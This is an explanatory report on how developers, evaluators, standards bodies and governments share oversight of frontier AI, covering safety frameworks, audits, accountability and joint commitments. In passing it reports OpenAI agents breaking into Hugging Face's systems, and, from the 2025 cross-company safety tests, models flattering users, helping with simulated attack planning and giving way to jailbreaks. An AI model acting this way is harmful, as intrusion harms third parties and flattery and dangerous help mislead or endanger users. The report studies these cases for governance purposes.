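# Network governance of frontier AI by developers, auditors and standards bodies

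## What is network governance, and who takes part in it for frontier AI?

Network governance is an arrangement in which independent organisations that depend on one another steer a shared activity, with no single authority over them all. Scholars of public administration and business developed the idea by studying subjects such as health services, regional economies and alliances between firms. Much of the checking of frontier AI is now organised this way. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models and systems that perform at or near the best current level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the leaders.

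A small number of companies develop frontier AI systems, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test the models or review the safety work. Standards bodies document good practice, and government institutes run their own tests. Legislatures have begun to require parts of this arrangement by law, but none of these organisations is in charge of the others.

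### Networks, markets and hierarchies

Sociologist Walter Powell's *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* (1990) contrasts networks with markets and hierarchies, and later writers start from that contrast. In a hierarchy, subordinates carry out a superior's orders, while in a market, parties trade at a price and need not owe each other anything afterwards. Participants in a network rely on reciprocal communication and exchange. Powell found examples in craft and high-technology industries and in regional economies.

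By then, political scientists had been studying networks in public decision-making for more than a decade. R. A. W. Rhodes described policy networks as formal and informal links between government and other actors, who share some beliefs and interests and continually negotiate over them. In 2005, Eva Sørensen and Jacob Torfing described governance networks as having many centres, unlike a state. Members make decisions by negotiation and comply out of trust and a sense of obligation, which over time develops into rules they make themselves. *Modes of Network Governance*, by Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis (2008), identifies a weakness in this arrangement, which is that members usually have limited formal accountability to the network's goals and nobody can force them to follow its rules.

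Hierarchies, markets and networks would handle the release of a new AI model differently. Under a hierarchy, a licensing authority would order tests and could forbid the release. In a pure market, buyers would compare safety records, and the developer with the worse record would lose sales. Under network governance, the developer invites an evaluator because sceptics discount what a company reports about itself. The evaluator accepts the developer's terms because it has no other way to see inside the model.

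Frontier AI came to be governed through a network mostly because developers hold the information and much of the expertise. Brundage and colleagues describe how these systems are built, tested and safeguarded as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Many of the details are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes an expert. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, says that governments that try to regulate AI directly have a "technical deficit". The technology also changes faster than most legislatures can amend a statute. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, because AI systems change constantly, an audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks of the assessment.

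Those explanations are incomplete. Provan and Kenis note that writers on networks long treated them as a natural answer to the failures of markets and hierarchies, and assumed that the results would be good. Political choice also played a part. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that in the United States, Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. This left more of the field to voluntary commitments. Each government can also regulate only within its own borders, while the systems cross all of them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on who controls the pace of frontier AI, draws a parallel with banking supervision, which began as an agreement among the supervised and became binding by statute only later.

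### Three ways to run a network

Provan and Kenis define a network narrowly as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own. Frontier AI as a whole fits this definition poorly, because a developer, an insurer and a standards committee share little beyond a general wish to avoid disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues also find no structure that connects the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Provan and Kenis's theory is more useful for smaller parts of the field.

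Network governance can take three forms. Under shared governance, the members run the network themselves, on roughly equal terms and without a separate administration. Under a lead organisation, one powerful member coordinates the key decisions, as a large manufacturer does for its suppliers. A network administrative organisation is a separate body that the members or a government set up solely to run the network. It may be a single coordinator or an office with a director, staff and a board.

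Which form works depends on four conditions: how widely the members trust one another, how many of them there are, how far they agree on the network's goals, and how much the task requires network-wide skills. Shared governance needs widespread trust, strong agreement, few members (Provan and Kenis suggest fewer than six to eight) and a task that requires few network-wide skills. A lead organisation can manage a moderate number of members who agree fairly little, provided that whatever trust exists centres on the leader. A separate administrative body suits larger networks whose tasks require many network-wide skills, provided that the members agree fairly well and trust one another enough to supervise the body together. The worse the form fits these conditions, the more likely the network is to fail, dissolve or change its form.

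The developers practise something like shared governance among themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive made the same commitment, though nobody had the power to order either of them to do it. There are few enough leading developers for this form of governance, but most of the other conditions for it look poor. Miles Brundage warns in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that suspicion between competitors leads to corner-cutting, and that this is already happening. The developers would also need considerable joint skills to share incident reports and produce evidence that a rival would believe. It is harder to tell how far they agree on goals. In public, the heads of the largest laboratories describe AI development as moving too quickly and argue that no single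 company can hold back by itself. But Provan and Kenis observe that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to cooperate, because competition makes them reluctant to share information. By their propositions, self-government among the developers should be fragile.

A developer's dealings with its evaluators look more like the lead-organisation form. Evaluators negotiate individual contracts for non-public access, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. This form can work when participants have little trust in each other, which suits a field of rivals and sceptics, but a known weakness is that the network tends to drift towards serving the leader's needs.

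The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that sets out best practices for developers, comes closest to a network administrative organisation. Europe's standards bodies resemble one only loosely, because they also serve many other industries. Government testing institutes fit none of the three forms. They rely largely on trust in their dealings with developers, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the British institute has earned enough of it to take part in pre-release tests.

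Every form of network governance also has to trade flexibility against stability, and shared governance strongly favours flexibility. A developer can quickly rewrite its safety framework when the evidence changes, but also when a rival gains ground. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives the example of Anthropic's revision of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The paper reports that outside observers called the revision a significant weakening and that Anthropic did not consult affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies about it.

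Provan and Kenis's theory is useful for describing who runs a network, but its predictions should be treated with caution when applied to frontier AI. They drew their propositions from the existing literature and their own observations of networks, none of which resembled a race between AI companies. *Modes of Network Governance Revisited* reviews about fifteen years of empirical work that cites them and finds an established research agenda that still needs more theory and testing.

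### The party in the middle

Auditors and certifiers are intermediaries between whoever makes a rule (the regulator) and whoever must follow it (the target). *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds intermediaries to the conventional model of regulation, which has only a regulator and a target. An intermediary may supply expertise, help the target comply, monitor the target's behaviour, tell the regulator how the rule works in practice, or give third parties a reason to trust the result.

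When a law requires a developer to have an outside auditor check its safety practices, the legislature is the regulator, the developer is the target and the auditor is the intermediary. There may be several intermediaries in a row. The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI turn the general wording of the EU's AI Act into technical requirements, partly at the European Commission's request. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) explains that once such a text becomes a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to conform to the Act. Information can also pass back to the regulator, when experience with a standard shows that part of the law is unworkable.

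The regulator in this model need not be a state. The ANNALS's *About this issue* (2017), which introduces the journal volume on the theory, applies it to all forms of regulation, including private ones. Frontier AI is an odd case because, where no law applies, the developer is both regulator and target. It writes the rule, has to obey it, and chooses the outsider who checks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects to this arrangement because the laboratories define safety, evaluate whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results.

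An outside auditor makes the arrangement less circular only if it can safely disagree with the developer. *Enriching the RIT framework*, the concluding essay by Abbott and his co-authors, stresses the importance of how intermediaries are selected, and by whom. Intermediaries have their own goals, which may differ from the regulator's, and they can become too powerful. Kruck (2017) asks how credit rating agencies, private firms that judge whether borrowers can repay, rose to "arguably excessive power" and why they have kept it. Even strong states work hard to preserve a top rating. Evaluators of frontier AI depend on the developers for access, so for now they are more likely to be too weak than too powerful.

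### Evaluation, audit, standard, certification, accreditation

News reports and company statements often use these words as if they meant the same thing. Suppose a developer claims its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help.

An evaluation is a test of a model, such as giving it a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. Other evaluations test how a model behaves, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. The result describes one version of the model under the conditions of the test, and doesn't show what the company did with the finding.

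Brundage and colleagues say that in a frontier AI audit, a third party must verify the developer's safety and security claims, judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, and have deep, secure access to non-public information. In the example, the auditor would ask which version the company tested, whether the tasks were hard enough, whether anyone left out bad results, and who read the report before the release. One audit may include many evaluations, and it can also cover matters that model tests don't, such as protection against theft or how a company makes safety decisions. The paper grades audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence they justify. It is advocacy as well as analysis, and its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which do auditing or similar work.

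A standard supplies the criteria. Brundage uses the word for any detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. A technical standard is narrower, because a recognised standard-setting organisation must have codified it. Either can exist without the other. The Frontier Model Forum's best practices are standards in the loose sense, as is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers detailed ways to comply with the AI Act. Brundage complains that technical standards often have few readers and sit behind a paywall.

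Certification is a third party's statement that an organisation or a product meets a standard. The standard must be precise enough to allow a yes or no answer. For the cyberattack claim, a certifier would need an agreed list of tasks, an agreed way of running them and a passing score. An auditor can work with less and report a mixed verdict with reasons.

Accreditation is one level higher, where a superior body confirms that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. Frontier AI auditing lacked such a system in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for auditors. They also proposed an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

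A different organisation may do each of these jobs. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists standardisation, certification and accreditation bodies separately from external auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which compares auditing across several industries, considers separately who defines the rules, who monitors the auditors and who enforces the consequences. A developer can therefore report truthfully that outsiders have evaluated its model even if no one has audited the company, no technical standard exists for the risk and no body has accredited the evaluator.

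### What counts as accountability

Accountability is an even looser term, and companies, regulators and critics all use it. The most useful definition for this subject is in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation. The mechanism is easier to check, since one can ask who the forum is in any arrangement and what it can do.

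Several familiar practices fall short of this definition. A developer that publishes a long report on a new model is being transparent, but its readers in general are not a forum, and the company does not have to answer their questions. Bovens regards openness as necessary for accountability but not enough for it. Consultation also differs from accountability, which examines past conduct. When Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment in September 2026, it invited people to help write a rule.

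Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists that sanctions must be possible, because otherwise an actor is only providing information without commitment, but he defines them broadly. Bad publicity counts, and the consequences may come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman or audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. By this definition, an evaluator with no power to stop anything can still be part of an accountability relationship, as long as somebody else acts on its findings.

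Some critics of the present arrangements define accountability more strictly, and others find it lacking. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a record of who decided what provides only answerability until the explanation can lead to correction, remedy or sanction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates accountability under the developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" because there is no forum to which they must justify their safety decisions. That rating is somewhat too sweeping. Bovens counts self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, as a basis for accountability. But he also requires that the actor not be free to give whatever account it pleases, and a developer that sets the scope of an audit and may decline the next one keeps much of that freedom. The rating also covers only voluntary commitments, which lack the consequences that the AI Act provides through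 fines.

### Who decides, who knows and who can compel

The participants hold very different powers. The table describes their usual positions; particular laws and contracts change some of the entries.

| Participant | What it decides | What it knows | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | Whether to train, release or withdraw a model; what their safety frameworks treat as dangerous; which outsiders get access | More than anyone else: training, internal tests, incidents, internal use of models | Their own staff and, by contract, evaluators and customers; never a rival |
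| Developers' joint bodies (Frontier Model Forum) | Which best practices to recommend | What members choose to share | Nothing in law |
| Evaluators (METR, Apollo Research) | Their methods and conclusions, within the agreed scope | Public information and whatever the developer lets them see | Nothing; they can warn, and publish where the contract allows |
| Standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC, ETSI) | The wording of technical requirements | What the experts on their committees bring | Nothing directly; a harmonised standard draws companies in because it eases proof of compliance |
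| Public testing institutes (such as the British one) | What to test within the agreed access, and what to advise their governments | Their own results, some of them from before release | Usually nothing; access rests on agreement |
| Legislatures and the agencies that enforce their laws | Legal duties and penalties | Public information and what the law obliges companies to report | Reports, audits and fines, within their own territory |
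| Insurers | Whether to cover AI risks, at what price and with which exclusions | What applicants disclose, and past claims | Conditions on companies that want cover |
| Customers, including governments as buyers | Whether to buy, and on what terms | How the product performs for them, and published findings | Terms in their own contracts |

In frontier AI governance, legal power and inside knowledge belong to different groups. Legislatures can punish but see little, evaluators see more but can only warn, and developers know the most and make the decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add investors, who they say could price in risk but more often reward speed.

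Brundage hopes that private pressure will fill some of the gap. He prefers federal legislation in the United States with fines for violations, but he also wants several independent sources of demand for the same standards, such as lower insurance premiums for companies that meet a higher bar, checks by investors before large loans, and conditions in purchasing contracts. A company that ignores one of these may still respond to another, and an industry would find it harder to capture them all. There is little evidence that insurance works this way, and Brundage doubts that cyber insurance, the nearest precedent, has been a great success. At the start of 2026, insurers were still asking national governments to decide whether they could exclude AI risks from their policies. Purchasing is more direct, because a health service or defence ministry can demand an audit as a condition of sale without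 waiting for a general law on AI.

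## How do developers set their own safety rules, alone and together?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed with their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve frameworks and finds that they share most of their components. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks.

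### From threshold to release

Every framework starts by naming capabilities that would call for more protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four such thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in work on novel agents. The other two thresholds cover systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and systems that automate research.

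Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard such a rule is to write. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled, so that two years of ordinary progress happened in one, and automation was a plausible cause of much of the speedup. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

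Next, the company tests whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying the tests in advance, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger too early. Its staff must instead use all the evidence to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. This leaves more to judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

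A positive result calls for safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans a release. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and protection against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

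At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

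| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025; under revision since August 2026) | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for misuse and for a merged area of misalignment and AI research; Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas |
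| Tests | Any relevant evidence, set out in a Risk Report every three to six months | Capability evaluations, with expert judgement | Early-warning evaluations within a wider assessment of whether the risk is acceptable |
| Response at a threshold | The company's own plans, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical | Security and deployment measures matched to the level |
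| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An internal governance body |
| Who may change the rules | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and after consulting the trust | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The company |

None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to release a model. Anthropic has the most developed checks on its own executives. If they want to go ahead mainly because rivals' models already impose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest version of that framework, welcomes the new capability levels and tighter security standard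 but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 was the first real use of its Critical level. In December 2025, the company had said it expected its next models to reach the High level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

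OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and consultation with experts. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the new caution to Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

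On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released the model two days later, with the most powerful cyber functions restricted to a small group and added safeguards for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt even work unrelated to security.

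OpenAI put its own flagship model in its most dangerous category, told the public within a day of first suspecting that the model belonged there, and accepted delays and annoyed customers. It probably would not have done so if its framework existed only for show, so the case is better evidence for self-regulation than sceptics might expect.

But OpenAI controlled each step. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet that level. The pauses in August were narrower than a general halt. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet designated the model Critical, and that it had the safeguards ready when it did. That reply is reasonable, but it means the company chose when its strictest rule began to apply. The model also existed before anyone judged it Critical, although the Critical level is meant to ensure protection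 during development.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, two weeks before OpenAI applied the old version to Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process with reviews before each stage of a model's life. The reviews are based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The Safety Advisory Group and a board committee oversee the process.

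A Critical rating has since come to set conditions on a model's sale more than prevent it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, to vetted customers. According to OpenAI, the model had helped to develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI sells the model because defenders can use it to repair software.

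### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's policy previously committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations on its own only in limited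 circumstances.

One such circumstance is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Another is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies.

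Critics object that a promise to pause is useful only when it is hard to keep, and that competition is the main thing that makes it hard. They say the new policy therefore removes the promise in exactly the cases it was meant for. The lead condition may also rarely hold, since Anthropic's chief executive describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. And if each developer waits for proof that the others will be careful, none of them has to go first. OpenAI similarly allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protection stronger than the rival's.

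GovAI's analysts narrowly side with Anthropic. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though their final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. This is a fair defence of candour, but it weakens the case for voluntary rules because it assumes that Anthropic would have broken its old promise under pressure.

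The February rewrite was one of many changes to Anthropic's policy. The first version required evaluations every three months. Anthropic completed one round three days late in the first year, and the next version lengthened the interval to six months because, the company said, the shorter one led to rushed testing. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to withstand. Between February and July 2026 it issued four further versions, three of which changed the definition of a threshold. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and most of the reasons are sensible. It also publishes a log of the changes, so outsiders can follow them. But because the company can revise a standard shortly before applying it, meeting that standard is weak evidence of restraint.

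The research threshold shows why wording matters. Version 3.4 specified that steady progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The following month, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR's staff saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

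On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its planned share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on what current models had done. Under version 2.1 of the policy, a similar threshold, a dramatic acceleration in AI development, triggered required safeguards, and the company promised not to train or deploy without them. Under the present policy, Anthropic plans to take steps such as logging all critical development work and searching the logs for threats, and it must get an outside review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report on models covered by the threshold.

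Anthropic did slow down that month, though no rule required it to. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company may extend the delay if progress on safety is disappointing. Anthropic can still pause without the pledge, but pausing is now a management decision that management can reverse. Amodei now argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and that regulators should have the power to block training and deployment.

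### Promises made together

Developers have also tried to make rules jointly, since the usual excuse for weakening a rule is that rivals have not adopted it. The broadest attempt is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a framework explaining this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The signatories also promised to assign internal responsibility for these duties and to explain how outsiders,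 such as governments and academics, take part.

The commitments made safety frameworks normal, and most of those in METR's comparison appeared after the Seoul summit. They did much less to make the frameworks strict. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own compliance, although researchers have since measured how well companies keep such promises. No signatory can expel or penalise another. Anthropic's policy change in 2026 exposed this weakness. A policy of pausing only in certain competitive conditions is hard to reconcile with a commitment not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain, but no body existed to rule on whether the policy broke the commitment.

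The Frontier Model Forum is a permanent organisation of some of the same companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its technical reports each cover a part of a safety framework, including risk thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and third-party assessment. The reports describe members' practices and where they overlap, which gives a company writing its first framework a starting point.

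In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and worrying new capabilities. If one company finds a trick that gets around its filters, the others can check whether it works on theirs. This kind of cooperation is relatively easy because every member gains from the warnings and gives away little that would help a rival sell more. But the members keep what they share confidential, so the public can't tell how often they use the agreement or whether it has prevented harm. The Forum has no power to inspect a member or stop a release.

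### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each gave the other access through its programming interface and relaxed some of the external safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. They published their results in August.

Anthropic's researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations that invited bad behaviour. They found that o3, which was trained to reason at length, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning an attack. Most models from both companies flattered users to some degree, and o3 was the main exception.

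OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that both were good at putting the developer's instructions above a user's conflicting ones. They were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. On questions that tempt a model to invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, so they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models but were less useful.

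Each company published findings that reflected badly on its own products and well on a competitor's. A rival also has the skills to test a frontier model and a motive to look hard for faults. But the exercise was limited. The models were already on sale, so the results could not affect their release, and neither company saw the other's training data, internal use of models or safety decisions. Each wrote its tests with its own models in mind, which makes the comparison uneven. The cooperation also did not extend to business. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said access for safety tests could continue.

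### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies' newest joint promise. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

Its clause on internal controls adds little, at least on paper, because all six companies already appear in METR's list of developers with safety frameworks. The clause on a board committee is more useful because it moves part of the responsibility from executives, who have products to launch, to directors, who have a legal duty to oversee them. OpenAI already has such a committee. But directors still owe their loyalty to the company, and their interest in safety may not extend to harm to people outside it.

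The biggest step is the clause that brings in an external auditor. Its worth depends on who selects the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, which would give the companies somebody to answer to. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks its word would risk displeasing the White House, which can be a serious sanction for a firm that wants government contracts. That sanction is also unpredictable and depends on who is president.

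### Where competition law draws the line

Competition law makes it risky for developers who say they cannot slow down alone to agree to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. If rivals agree to delay their models or cap the computing power they use, a court could see the agreement as a cartel's plan to restrict output.

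Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. Anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful in some industry must persuade Congress to change the law. European law is somewhat more permissive. It exempts agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction goes no further than necessary.

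This suspicion is reasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies could clean exhaust better than the law required, but had in effect assured one another that none of them would try to. A joint safety standard for AI could likewise become a limit that no developer tries to exceed.

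The law allows much of what developers do now. They can exchange warnings about attacks, publish best practices and develop common tests, as long as they don't share prices or product plans. A company can also pause on its own, as Anthropic did in November, or watch its rivals and decide independently to match them. The competitor clauses in Anthropic's policy follow the second approach, which may explain why they depend on evidence about rivals and not on any agreement with them. A coordinated pause would best address Anthropic's collective action problem, but it is the hardest measure to arrange without a government's help.

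### Hostages of each other

The best-known success of peer regulation in a dangerous industry is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies set it up in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, tells its story. The title refers to the operators' realization that a bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

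INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The teams compare what they see with detailed standards of good operation and give the plant a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose business he is endangering. INPO also collects reports of mishaps and passes on the lessons. The industry's mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover, which made it very hard for a company to leave.

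Peer pressure had limits even here. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints about the management to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the regulator in the background, which had powers that INPO lacked.

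Some of these conditions exist among AI developers, who partly share a reputation. After the Hugging Face break-in, other laboratories came under scrutiny along with OpenAI. A real catastrophe would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But no accident has yet frightened all their chief executives at once, as Three Mile Island did in the nuclear industry, and a lesser accident at one company may send its customers to another.

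The biggest difference is competition. In INPO's formative years, most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's control room without learning anything that would help win customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector would need to see their most valuable secrets. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 involved much less access than that. Both companies have since pledged to let evaluators work inside them, which may avoid the problem because evaluators have no competing model to sell.

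INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like, because reactors changed slowly and many of the people who ran them had trained in the same nuclear navy. Frontier developers are still rewriting their definitions of danger every few months, and Anthropic calls its outside reviews an experiment because there are no established procedures for them. The developers also have no insurer that can require them to join the Frontier Model Forum, and the United States has no federal regulator with a general power to close a laboratory. A government could supply such a regulator sooner than anything else INPO relied on, and Amodei's proposals for legislation would create one.

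## Who writes technical standards for frontier AI, and can they keep up?

To judge more than whether a developer kept its own promises, an auditor needs criteria that the developer did not write. In most industries, technical standards provide these criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the best-known standards for AI. European committees write others to support the AI Act, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues voluntary guidance. None of these bodies has published a formal standard for testing whether a frontier model has dangerous capabilities, so evaluators have begun to write rules for their own work.

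### From proposal to publication

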